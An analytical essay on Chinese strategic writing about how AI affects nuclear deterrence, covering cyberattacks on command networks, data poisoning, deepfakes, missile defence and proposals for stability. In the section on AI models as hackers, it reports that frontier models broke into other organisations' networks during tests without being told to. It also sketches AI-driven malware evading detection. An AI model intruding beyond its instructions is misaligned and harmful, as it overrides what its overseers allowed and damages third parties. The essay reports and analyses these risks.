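A cyberattack on China's command system could cut off or delay data from a warning satellite, so that leaders did not see an attack coming, or insert false data, so that they saw one that was not happening. It could also block orders to the launch crews or lock the crews out of their computers. Only these last two would directly stop China from retaliating. Losing satellite data would matter less if China planned to wait for the first explosion before retaliating than if it planned to launch on warning.

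According to Chinese work summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, could search large amounts of data for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. Malicious software could use AI to rewrite its own code and avoid detection, or to find "zero-day" flaws, which the maker of the targeted software does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

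In a 2021 journal article, analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued that an AI-enabled attack in a crisis could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that the victim would have little time to detect it, identify the attacker and issue a warning. This would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still worked, especially for a country with a launch-on-warning posture. The analysts were describing a danger they expected, before language models made AI-assisted hacking a common subject.

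The chain of events they describe has a weak point, because a leader whose screens go dark may not know whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a fault, and starting a nuclear war on that evidence would be reckless. China also has a reason to wait because it keeps most of its warheads off its missiles. But this practice makes its communications more important. An American submarine on alert can launch soon after one short message, while Chinese commanders may need to direct storage sites, transport units and launch brigades for hours, perhaps after nuclear explosions have damaged the network. An intruder would have all that time to interfere.

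Central control adds to the danger. If Wu is right that China has preferred political control to survivability, its launch crews probably don't have permission to fire on their own. A crew that received no order would presumably not fire, even if its missiles had survived.

The usual defence is to have several separate links. If an attacker had an independent 50 per cent chance of cutting each of five links, at least one would survive 97 per cent of the time. If all five ran the same software, and the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw that disabled it, that figure would fall to 50 per cent. A 2021 article in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* recommends more redundancy, defences designed for each piece of infrastructure, and network layouts that are harder to predict and map. Such layouts would also help against an AI program searching for the most important connections.

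AI also helps defenders find flaws and intruders before they do damage. Some Chinese experts expect a race in which each country keeps finding weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems and repairing its own. Defenders would have the easier task if they could use AI to check all their software before installing it, but old equipment in remote bases is difficult to update.

Chinese experts cite efforts by the Bush and Obama administrations to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks as evidence that the threat is real. These efforts are good evidence of American intentions towards a hostile nuclear state, but China is a much harder target, and sabotaging a weapons programme over several years is different from stopping a launch at a chosen minute. An attacker cannot safely rehearse on the real network, and a routine update might remove the flaw the attack relies on the day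 before it is launched. A president planning to disarm China would be very unlikely to rely on a cyberattack alone, because failure could lead to nuclear retaliation against American cities.

A cyberattack could still cause a nuclear crisis that nobody wanted. A country that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell spying from preparations for an attack. Third parties could exploit this uncertainty, and some Chinese analysts warn that terrorists or other groups could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each other.

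Autonomous software makes it even harder to judge an intruder's purpose. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang, the co-author of the article on American military AI, published proposals from a dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. Sisson pointed out that an AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, so the country it attacked might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang described how one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the response for an attack, and both could escalate before a human understood what had happened. According to AsiaOne, a government whose nuclear command network was affected could have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it.

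### Poisoned data and deepfakes

An attacker who cannot break into a command network could try to mislead the people and programs that use it. Data poisoning, in its strict sense, means planting false examples in an AI system's training data. The shortage of nuclear data makes this easier. Twenty planted examples would make up about 9 per cent of a dataset that began with 200 real ones, but only about 0.002 per cent of one that began with a million.

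The *PLA Daily* article on drone swarms applies the idea more broadly. An adversary who knew how a model weighed different kinds of information could reveal some and hide the rest to lead it to a wrong conclusion. If a program judged the risk of an American attack partly by counting bombers at a certain base, for example, the United States could move some of them into hangars before a strike. Armies have long used such tricks, but a program may respond to a pattern that no human analyst would think to question, and the adversary might discover it by testing a similar program.

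Ding and Jiang worry about the reverse case, in which someone deceives an American system. Forged radar signals, jammed orders or misleading sensor data could make it misjudge events and even lead to an unnecessary nuclear attack. China might be the target, so it has an interest in the reliability of American software as well as its own.

The 2021 journal article that includes the defence university's warning also discusses deepfakes, realistic but false videos or recordings made with AI. Someone could fake a conversation between senior leaders or commanders and leak it to another country's intelligence service, which could convince that country's government that an attack was coming. A deepfake probably could not directly cause a missile launch, because crews act on coded orders that they can check. The risk is greater in the days before a decision, when analysts are judging the other side's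 intentions and may have no second source.

The two PLA institutes also warned in 2026 that unreliable data could disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. This could happen if a program at a missile base misread an image and programs at two higher headquarters each summarised the report, leaving a commander at the top with several documents that agree but all repeat a single error. The warning is evidence that military researchers see dangers in giving AI a larger role in China's own command system.

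### AI models as hackers in 2026

When the defence university's analysts wrote in 2021, an AI system that could break into a real network by itself was largely a prediction. Biddle writes that by 2026 the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' networks during internal tests. He compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it.

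This evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures, not from official evaluations. It shows that AI agents can find and use flaws in commercial systems, sometimes without being told to. It also makes Sisson's worry about a system exceeding its orders less hypothetical, although nobody had given these models a military task.

In these incidents, the models broke into the networks of other companies, which does not show that an American agency could enter China's nuclear networks. Nuclear states normally keep their command networks off the public internet, and an AI agent cannot search for flaws in a computer it has no connection to. An attacker would first need a way in, such as a corrupted component, an infected maintenance laptop or a person inside. AI might help to prepare any of these, but an intelligence agency would still have to get it into place. An agency that had already done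 so would keep it secret, so Chinese planners cannot take the lack of public evidence as proof that their networks are safe.

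## Missile defence, the American lead in AI, and the combined effect on retaliation

A Chinese missile that survives an attack and receives its launch order still has to get past American defences. A defence too small to stop a full Chinese attack might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, so better tracking and better interception reinforce each other. Some Chinese authors worry more broadly that the country with the best AI will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

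### What AI could do for interceptors

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for about 20 minutes and re-enters the atmosphere in the last minute or so. The US homeland defence system fires interceptors while the warhead is coasting. Each interceptor releases a small vehicle that steers into the warhead and destroys it by collision.

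AI could help missile defences track warheads earlier. Satellites can easily see a burning engine, but a coasting warhead is small and cold, and the defence has to piece its path together from faint detections by several sensors. An earlier track leaves time to fire one interceptor and fire another only if the first misses. If 20 warheads are coming and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, firing two at every warhead uses 40 interceptors. Firing one at each, then one at the four or so that remain, uses about 24 and stops just as many.

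Telling warheads from decoys is harder, because space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside a heavy warhead. Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and nine balloons, and the defence has 40 of the same interceptors. If it can't tell the objects apart, 40 shots at 100 objects will destroy about three warheads, and seven will get through. If a program recognises 90 per cent of the warheads and mistakes 10 per cent of the balloons for warheads, the defence has 18 objects to shoot at and can fire twice at each, so only one or two warheads get through.

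AI could help missile defence most by telling warheads from decoys, but it would need examples to learn from. American sensors can observe Chinese warheads and decoys only when China tests them, and China could then change its decoys or hide its warheads inside balloons.

Once the defence has picked its targets, it must decide which interceptor to fire at which object, and when. Computers have solved such problems for decades, so AI would probably add little.

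Ding and Jiang write that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to all these tasks and to testing. Their source, a Pentagon news story from August 2021 about the "potential" of AI in missile defence, is good evidence of American interest but does not show that AI has improved any interceptions.

### How well interception works

The United States has had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California since 2017, and interceptors of this type have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests since 1999. Crews generally know that a target is coming in a test, but they might not in a war. At a hit rate of 55 per cent, firing four interceptors at each warhead gives about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, if the misses are independent. The 44 interceptors could then be fired at 11 warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. If the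 interceptors missed for a shared reason, such as a convincing decoy, the extra shots would help much less.

Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most would be too far away at launch. Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Responses to the U.S. "Golden Dome" Missile Defense Initiative*, a paper for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, describes a Chinese state media article that cites two very different American estimates. The American Physical Society, a scientific association, found that stopping ten solid-fuel intercontinental missiles would take 16,000 interceptors. Fred Kennedy, a former director of the US Space Development Agency, thought the United States could assemble 273 within months and intercept 96 per cent of missiles. At the Physical Society's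 ratio of 1,600 interceptors per missile, a fleet of 273 would usually have none within reach of a launch.

Faster software would help here by giving interceptors more time to fly. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, detection takes 45 seconds and the decision to fire takes 30. An interceptor flying at four kilometres per second then has 105 seconds, enough to travel 420 kilometres. If AI removed the decision time entirely, the interceptor could travel 540 kilometres and cover an area about 65 per cent larger, so the defence would need about 40 per cent fewer interceptors. That cut would still leave the Physical Society's total at nearly 10,000.

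### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence in January 2025, and in May he presented it as Golden Dome, with a target date of 2029. The United States built its existing homeland defences against countries like North Korea and Iran. Golden Dome would also protect against China and Russia, according to *Golden Dome for America*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

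Golden Dome's eventual size and cost are uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (2025) cites an upper estimate of $542 billion from the Congressional Budget Office, based on older plans for stopping one or two North Korean missiles. Asked about the figure, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, said he had "never seen an early estimate that was too high".

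China's government objected at once to the American Golden Dome plan. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was "obsessed with seeking absolute security for itself" (CBS News), and her ministry urged Washington to abandon the system (Zhao Jia, *China urges US to safeguard global strategic stability*, 2025). Defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said American weapons in space would "once again open the Pandora's box" (China Daily, 2025). Presidents Xi and Putin condemned the plan in joint statements in May 2025 and again in Beijing a year later (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, 2026).

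Such statements are easy to make, and Van Oudenaren points out that they ignore China's own nuclear build-up and its reluctance to join arms talks with Washington and Moscow. Beijing's behaviour in 2017 is better evidence that it takes the subject seriously. After the United States deployed a missile defence battery in South Korea, China put heavy economic pressure on the country, despite American assurances that the battery was meant to stop North Korean missiles.

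Chinese experts think Golden Dome goes further than earlier programmes. Two scholars writing in the journal of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations called it a "fundamental break" from defences aimed at minor nuclear states. Guo Xiaobing, who directs the same think tank's arms control centre, objected to its "left-of-launch" capabilities, meaning ways to disable a missile before it takes off. These would depend on tracking launchers, which also worries Chinese writers on AI. Chinese authors writing in a magazine guessed that the system would include an undersea surveillance network, which could also look for submarines.

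Chinese experts also doubt that the United States can build Golden Dome. CSIS found that they cited a weak industrial base, trouble with a new interceptor, the American national debt, and the chance that the next president would cancel the project. The state media article that quoted the Physical Society concluded that Golden Dome would damage stability whether it was a real threat or a "paper tiger". A defence that does not work cannot stop Chinese warheads, but it could still damage stability if an American president believed in it and took greater risks.

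The official complaints that Van Oudenaren and CSIS report are about interceptors, weapons in space and attacks on missiles before launch, and do not mention AI. Chinese officials would therefore probably object to Golden Dome just as strongly if it used no AI.

### Ding and Jiang's case for a stronger incentive to strike first

Ding and Jiang give the fullest Chinese account of how these dangers combine. They argue that AI could weaken crisis stability by strengthening both American attack and defence, which would give the United States more to gain from striking first.

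Ding and Jiang write that AI may improve the guidance, endurance and decision speed of American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them, so that more would get through Chinese defences. It may also make China's missile bases and submarines easier to find and destroy, which they consider especially dangerous for China because of its no-first-use pledge. Finally, AI may help the United States intercept China's retaliation. All three changes would shift the balance of attack and defence in America's favour. Citing the American scholar Stephen Van Evera, Ding and Jiang conclude that nuclear war becomes more likely when attack has the upper hand.

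Improvements in attack weapons add the least to the argument that AI could weaken China's second strike. A disarming strike on China would rely mainly on ballistic missiles, which China has little ability to intercept, so better bombers would make little difference. They would matter more in a conventional war.

The argument depends most on the weakening of China's second strike. Ding and Jiang's reasoning on this point is sound, but their evidence is thin. If the United States could find nearly all of China's launchers, it would have more incentive to strike first, but none of the American programmes they cite is known to be able to find that many.

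Their evidence on defence is also weak. Their main working example is Pathfinder, the American radar software for detecting drones, bombers and cruise missiles. Nearly all the Chinese weapons that can reach the United States are ballistic missiles, so Pathfinder would do little to stop Chinese retaliation.

Ding and Jiang also don't explain why missile defence can make war more likely. Defence usually discourages war because an attacker expects to fail, but missile defence could protect the country that strikes first from retaliation. Chinese complaints about American missile defence make sense only with this step in the theory, though an American could reply that the same interceptors would also protect the United States from a Chinese first strike.

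The last step in the argument, that this advantage would give the United States an incentive to strike first, is the most doubtful. If a first strike reduced the number of Chinese warheads landing on the United States from 100 to seven, the result would still be a catastrophe, and a president who expected no war would have no reason to accept it. A president would have an incentive to strike first only if he or she believed that China was about to launch anyway. Better American AI and missile defences would therefore be most dangerous in a severe crisis, especially if Washington did not trust China's no-first-use pledge.

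The Chinese and Russian governments make a similar argument that does not involve AI. According to CSIS, their May 2025 statement warns that the United States and its allies could carry out a first strike and then use missile defences "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is the closest official Chinese policy comes to the reasoning of Ding and Jiang, who also argue that AI would make both the first strike and the missile defences more effective.

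### How many warheads would arrive

A simple sum shows how the dangers combine:

warheads that arrive = warheads × share surviving × share receiving orders × share penetrating

Suppose China has 150 warheads that can reach the United States. If a fifth of them survive an attack, nine-tenths of the survivors receive launch orders, and four-fifths of those launched get through American defences, about 22 arrive. The table shows what happens if these shares fall, and how many warheads China would then need for 22 to arrive. All the shares are illustrative assumptions.

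| | Share surviving | Share receiving orders | Share penetrating | Arrive, out of 150 | Warheads needed for 22 to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22 | 150 |
| Better tracking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11 | 300 |
| Better interception | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 14 | 240 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 | 480 |
| Both, with a cyberattack on command | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 720 |

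Two American improvements that would each reduce China's retaliation by a third to a half would together reduce it by more than two-thirds. China would need more than three times as many warheads to make up for both by numbers alone. A Chinese planner therefore has a reason to want a much larger arsenal even if each American improvement is modest.

The calculation treats the shares as independent, but a smaller retaliation is also easier to intercept. Suppose the United States has 44 interceptors that each hit half the time. If China launches 27 warheads, as in the starting case, the defence can fire one interceptor at each and a second at 17 of them, and about nine warheads get through. If China launches only 14, the defence can fire three at each, and one or two get through. Under these assumptions, roughly halving the number of surviving warheads cuts the number that get through by more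 than four-fifths.

The number of interceptors also limits the defence. With 480 warheads and the lower survival rate, China would launch about 43, roughly one for each of the 44 interceptors. Any warhead beyond the 44th would face no interceptor, however good the software. This is why missile defence threatens a small arsenal much more than a large one.

### What a few warheads can deter

The number of warheads that arrive could vary widely around the average of seven. If each warhead's fate were independent, the chance that none of the 150 arrived would be only about one in a thousand. But their fates would be linked, because one flaw in the tracking software could cause the strike to miss dozens of launchers at once. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the strike works well and about three warheads arrive, and a 10 per cent chance that tracking fails, 60 per cent of the force survives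 and about 40 arrive. The average is still about seven, but a president would have to consider the possibility of 40, and nobody could test the tracking beforehand against a whole country on alert.

The uncertainty that would make an American president hesitate to test China's deterrent might also lead China's leaders to doubt it. In the same example, there is about a one in 20 chance that no Chinese warheads arrive even when the American strike goes no better than expected.

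Many strategists think a few warheads are enough, because no political aim would justify losing even one large city. History suggests that deterrence still requires some minimum force. Wu, who thinks an attacker's uncertainty is what protects China, says the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons in 1969, almost five years after China's first test. He says the superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile, in the mid-1970s, and that Chinese leaders were not confident in that ability until the mid-1980s. If he is right, Chinese leaders doubted their deterrent for about a decade after their adversaries began to take it seriously, and they could be doing so again.

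The Soviet Union made threats in 1969 but did not attack, so a weak deterrent may prevent an attack without preventing threats.

### The fear of falling behind

In *Intelligent Autonomous Weapon* (Huang, 2020), Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argues that AI can find hidden nuclear weapons much faster than people can and guide more accurate strikes against them. He expects this to make the leader in AI more willing to use or threaten to use strategic nuclear weapons to force another country to give way on major issues, even if their nuclear forces were equal. A country losing a conventional war against an opponent with more advanced AI might turn to smaller, tactical nuclear weapons.

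Huang supports the first step with American research on tracking, but gives no case of a country winning concessions because it had better AI. The United States has had far more nuclear weapons than China for six decades, and this has not settled their dispute over Taiwan. A threat to start a nuclear war is also hard to believe if even a few missiles might be fired in return. Two of Huang's own claims weaken the broader fear. He writes that hypersonic weapons can defeat every existing air and missile defence, in which case interception would do little to limit China's retaliation, and that China's AI is not far behind the West's overall.

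In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on AI in American military strategy, Liu and Li (2024) describe competition in new technologies as "winner takes all". They think the leader could gain an overwhelming advantage, so every country tries to develop more and better technology than its rivals, and the situation may get out of control. They also say AI helped Ukraine hold off a much stronger Russia, which, if true, weakens their claim that the winner takes all.

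The most obvious American lead is in hardware. Ding and Jiang name Nvidia as the leading maker of AI processors and urge China to improve its chips, networks and data storage. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Chips matter most for training large general-purpose models, which both militaries could use to sort intelligence or find flaws in software. Recognising a launcher in a photograph or a warhead among decoy balloons takes far less computing power and is limited mainly by a shortage of data. An American lead in chips therefore does not necessarily mean an equal lead in finding or intercepting missiles.

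China cannot easily check how large the American lead in AI is. Satellites can photograph interceptor silos, but Ding and Jiang point out that military AI can run on ordinary computers, where inspectors would struggle to find it. They cite Li Bin's argument that countries arm in response to the threat they perceive, which may be greater than the actual threat. On Horowitz's argument, this could matter even if American AI achieves very little. He expects that, other things being equal, countries that doubt their second strike are more likely to use AI dangerously in their own nuclear systems than countries that are confident in theirs.

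### Superintelligence

Ding and Jiang, Huang, and Liu and Li write about image recognition, decision aids and drones. They do not discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field, so their articles do not show how Chinese strategists think it would affect deterrence.

Some American strategists' claims about AI could easily alarm a Chinese reader. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The essay itself is more cautious. It says that very advanced AI might expose submarines and mobile missiles, but that the advantage would probably be brief and hard to measure, because AI would also help the side that is hiding. For example, a country could insert fake images into a satellite feed or send out underwater drones that imitate the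 sound of a missile submarine. The essay suggests that this uncertainty could set off an arms race, but could also make a first strike less tempting.

Some of the proposed detection methods are doubtful. One is to detect neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, from missile exhaust. Burning rocket fuel does not produce neutrinos in useful quantities, so even a very capable AI could not detect missiles this way.

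The essay's comparison with the first nuclear weapons is more useful. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft found radioactive traces in the air. A rival's superintelligence would probably leave no comparable evidence, so a government might overestimate the other side's progress or learn of it too late. The essay advises American officials to tone down their claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition that the United States may no longer have the money or industry to dominate.

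## Chinese proposals for rebuilding asymmetric strategic stability

Many Chinese authors think that a nuclear competition is already under way and that the United States caused it by undermining the unequal balance that let China keep a small arsenal. Their proposals for restoring that balance range from an American statement to a much larger Chinese force. Most of these proposals are older than the current worry about AI.

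### How the balance is supposed to have eroded

In the texts that Kaufman and Waidelich surveyed, mutual vulnerability requires that each side can retaliate and that only nuclear weapons can disable nuclear forces, so that everyone can tell who used nuclear weapons first. Many Chinese authors think both conditions are failing, because conventional missiles, cyberattacks and space weapons could now disable part of a nuclear force without a nuclear explosion. Luo Xi wrote in 2018 that prompt conventional missiles would let the United States strike pre-emptively without using nuclear weapons first. Jiang Tianjiao wrote in 2021 that a country that builds conventional weapons to depend less on nuclear ones paradoxically makes everyone's nuclear weapons more vulnerable, and so makes nuclear war more likely.

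AI was a minor part of this argument. Jiang listed it among disruptive technologies, along with missile defence and hypersonic weapons. But only a handful of the surveyed authors treated it as a new field of warfare, and many of those saw it mainly as an aid to cyberattack.

Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, reports similar concerns among leading Chinese scholars, who think two decades of American investment in missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and satellites that detect moving vehicles has put serious pressure on China's ability to retaliate. These satellites use radar, and a moving lorry slightly changes the frequency of the echo, which distinguishes it from the ground. This method can't detect a launcher that has stopped.

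Niu, a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua, also describes how the Chinese debate narrowed. In 2000 Shi Yinhong, then at a PLA academy, argued that China should let the United States build its missile defences and not massively increase its own forces. Other scholars disputed this for several years. By about 2020 only the arguments for a larger force could still be heard. Niu links the change to the collapse in relations between the two countries, so improved American technology was probably not the only cause.

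### One idea, several names

"Asymmetric strategic stability", which would be 非对称战略稳定 in Chinese, is a convenient English label for several related Chinese phrases. Zou and Liu's 2019 article uses 非对称性战略平衡, "asymmetric strategic balance", in its title, and Hu Gaochen's 2021 article uses 不对称核稳定, "asymmetric nuclear stability". Other authors make the same argument but write only of "strategic stability".

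The phrase has also been used in diplomacy. Chinese participants discussed it at an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in June 2016. According to the meeting report, quoted by Kaufman and Waidelich, their aim seemed to be "reassuring the US that China was not seeking parity". China's nuclear stockpile has grown greatly since then, which makes that reassurance harder to believe.

### Recognition and limits

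The simplest remedy would be for Washington to say that it accepts mutual vulnerability with China. American strategists have argued about this for years, and Pacific Forum's *US-China Mutual Vulnerability* (2022) is devoted to the question. In *Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability*, Perkovich (2022) argues that both governments will have the resources to keep each other's societies vulnerable for the foreseeable future, in which case the statement would only acknowledge an existing fact.

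A U.S. statement accepting mutual vulnerability would reassure Chinese specialists, but it would not remove any interceptors or satellites, and a later president could withdraw it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a much firmer, legally binding acceptance of vulnerability, yet the United States withdrew from it after 30 years with six months' notice.

Hu focuses more on hardware. He accuses the United States of "strategic opportunism" in his article's title, and Kaufman and Waidelich cite him among those who fear that missile defence could embolden Washington to act more aggressively towards China. He also warns that anti-submarine warfare could pressure a country to fire its submarines' missiles before it loses them. Ding and Jiang cite his article in their work on AI.

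Hu's most useful contribution is to distinguish point defences from national defences. Point defences protect a capital, a command centre or a missile base, and Hu thinks they improve stability because they help a country to retaliate. National defences protect the whole country and weaken the other side's retaliation. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. About four silos survive. If point defences stop half the warheads, about 36 survive, while the defender's cities remain as exposed as before.

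Under this rule, the United States and China could each defend their own missile bases without alarming the other. AI makes the rule harder to apply because if software merges the data from every radar, a radar that guards one base can also help guide interceptors that protect the whole country. China was angry about the battery in South Korea in 2017 partly because of a radar of this kind.

Other scholars prefer negotiated limits. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang draws lessons for Beijing from the American-Soviet talks and stresses regular dialogue and openness about modernisation. In *What is nuclear order?*, Jiang (2026) prefers gradual reform, and the version on Fudan's website includes proposals for bilateral talks on transparency and a summit of five nuclear powers on reducing risk. Niu regrets that neither side took such steps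 when they might have prevented an arms race. He says the United States could have recognised vulnerability and limited missile defence, while China could have been more transparent and held regular military talks on nuclear weapons.

### Ge Hanwen and assured destruction

In *从冷战经验到大国竞争* (2025), an article on American nuclear strategy since 1945, Ge Hanwen, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, argues that only an assured capacity to destroy the United States will change American intentions.

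Ge takes his evidence from the Cold War. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, he writes, it was tempted to use them, and until the early 1950s its government seriously considered preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. In 1950 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 45 to 90 bombs by the middle of 1952. General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force warned that even an enemy with somewhat fewer bombs could destroy America's main cities. As Soviet forces grew, American leaders became more careful, and nuclear weapons came to serve mainly to deter other nuclear weapons. Ge concludes that nuclear powers reach "mutually assured cooperation" only through mutually assured destruction, and says that history has already verified this.

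The history Ge sets out only partly supports his argument. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, the United States adopted "flexible response", a plan for graduated, limited nuclear strikes meant to keep its threats believable. Both countries kept building weapons through the 1970s and 1980s, until each could, in Ge's words, destroy the earth dozens of times over. President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, long after mutual destruction was assured, and if Long and Green are right, American forces kept hunting Soviet mobile missiles and submarines throughout. Vulnerability did help to produce the 1972 treaties, which supports Ge's case, but it did not stop the United States from looking for a way out of vulnerability. Chinese writers on AI now fear that search.

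Ge does not say how much destruction is enough. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, defined assured destruction as the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His staff thought this would take about 400 megatons, far more than a handful of surviving Chinese warheads could deliver. If Ge means anything like McNamara's standard, he is asking for a far larger force than Wu and others who rely on uncertainty think China needs, and the Chinese and American arsenals might not remain very unequal.

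The article mentions AI once, in a list of fields that the American idea of "integrated deterrence" combines. Ge's remedy would be the same if AI were left out. Washington has repeatedly asked for strategic stability talks since 2010, and Ge reads these requests as an attempt to "freeze" China's forces and keep American superiority.

Zhao writes in the Foreign Affairs article *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* that Beijing expects a stronger deterrent to make American officials treat China as a peer and stop challenging its core interests. Beijing sees Washington's greater caution over Taiwan since President Trump returned to office as proof that this works. But Trump has also wanted business deals with China, which could explain the caution on its own. Other American reactions have gone the opposite way. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission advised the United States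 to deploy shorter-range nuclear forces in the Asia-Pacific.

### Economic and political ties

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting propose a broader model of stability, which adds economic and political ties to the military balance. The idea also has roots in the PLA. Li Jingping, of its National Defense University, wrote an older essay on building stability by looking "beyond strategic weapons". He observed that the United States still had a huge military lead but was losing ground in other fields. The relationship therefore looks less unequal once those fields count.

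Trade could strengthen stability in ordinary times, because both governments would lose a great deal from a break in ties long before any war. It would help least in the situation that most worries Chinese planners, because an American president who believed that Chinese missiles were about to launch would not weigh lost exports against American cities. Governments can also use economic ties as weapons, as the American restrictions on chips have shown.

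Political ties have received more official attention. When Trump visited Beijing on 14 May 2026, Xi proposed "constructive strategic stability" as the new description of the relationship. Trump approved and the White House confirmed it, according to *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua's CISS. The formula does not limit any weapon. It fits an old pattern in Chinese writing, noticed by the American scholar Christopher Twomey, of tying nuclear stability to good political relations. Twomey therefore thought China would see little benefit in further American and Russian nuclear cuts, because it was worried about missile defence and advanced conventional weapons. Better relations make those weapons less frightening, but the weapons would remain if relations soured.

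### How far the surviving share can fall

If AI keeps reducing the share of China's weapons that would survive an attack, then to retaliate with the same number China would need twice as many warheads each time that share halved. If 150 were enough when a fifth survived, it would need 600 with 5 per cent surviving and 1,200 with 2.5 per cent. At about 1.7 per cent it would need 1,770, as many as the United States has deployed, and the balance would no longer be asymmetric.

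The share probably cannot fall that far, because the attacker must use warheads on every target. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 475 or so intercontinental launchers would take 950, more than half of the deployed American force, and the United States would still have to deter Russia. If China had 900 launchers, the United States could not aim two warheads at each, however good its software, unless it took more warheads out of storage. Two countries with unequal arsenals can therefore remain in a stable balance despite better tracking if the smaller arsenal is spread over enough separate targets. Putting several warheads on one missile weakens this protection, because one American hit would destroy them all.

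The time China would need to build more warheads is a more serious problem than the number it would need. If the surviving share fell by a third, China would need 75 more warheads able to reach the United States. At the 20 or so a year that SIPRI estimates for 2025, that would take nearly four years, while the software update that caused the fall might take months. China's leaders could spend those years doubting their deterrent. A planner who expects such surprises will want the extra warheads in advance. Niu heard this reasoning from Chinese experts at an unofficial dialogue in Shanghai in March 2024. They said that American counterforce had always been able to offset China's small increases, so a "leap forward" would secure survivability "once and for all".

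That is a coherent reason for a build-up, but "once and for all" is too hopeful. The United States can respond with more warheads or interceptors, so a leap forward could set off an arms race.

### Whether a promise not to track could be verified

China could ask the United States not to use AI to track nuclear forces, but compliance would be hard to verify. Ding and Jiang say that military AI makes arms harder to control and less transparent. A US agency could delete a banned program for an inspection and restore a copy the next day, or it could keep a detector built for air-defence launchers and retrain it on pictures of nuclear launchers.

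The promise would also be hard to keep even in good faith. To avoid tracking nuclear launchers, an American system would first have to identify which launchers are nuclear, and it might not be able to do that with a missile like the DF-26. China could help by declaring which units are nuclear, but that would give away some of the information it wants to protect.

Arms control depends on each side observing the other's weapons. The 1972 treaties protected the satellites that each side used to check compliance. The 1991 START treaty compromised on mobile missiles by letting each side count the other's launchers at their bases while leaving the launchers free to disperse. This made sense when counting a launcher at its base was much easier than tracking it once it dispersed, but AI narrows that difference.

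Limits on hardware would be easier to check, as the table shows.

| Possible American limit | How China could check it | How the limit could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range interceptors in silos | Satellite photographs | More interceptors on ships or in orbit |
| Radar satellites | Following every satellite in orbit | Use of commercial or allied satellites |
| No drones or underwater vehicles in agreed areas | Chinese radar, sonar and patrols | Vehicles too quiet to detect |
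| No software for tracking nuclear launchers | No known method | Retraining a permitted program |

The limit on interceptors is the most promising, because it would cap what AI could add to missile defence without mentioning AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set such a limit, which after 1974 was 100 interceptors at one site. The part about satellites is the weakest, because the United States also uses them to watch ships and conventional missiles and would be very unlikely to give them up.

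An unverifiable promise can still have some value. China and Russia agreed in 1994 not to aim strategic missiles at each other, although crews can restore the coordinates within minutes. Beijing considers its no-first-use pledge important even though nobody can verify it. China would therefore find it awkward to dismiss an American pledge on tracking as unverifiable, and Washington would find it just as awkward to offer one while doubting China's pledge. A breach would at least have consequences if a leak exposed it. A joint report by the Shanghai Institutes and Carnegie (2021) discussed how to keep cyber operations from destabilising Chinese and American nuclear command systems, which sets a precedent for discussing this kind of restraint. Li and Perkovich were on the teams that wrote it, and they consulted Cai.

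### American objections

Some Americans reject mutual vulnerability on principle because they believe a president's first duty is to protect the population. Perkovich answers that China can afford to restore its ability to retaliate whatever the United States does. This argument is persuasive about the long run but weaker about a crisis, when destroying half of the incoming warheads could save millions of lives. American planners will not easily give up the capability to do that, even though it may have helped to cause the crisis.

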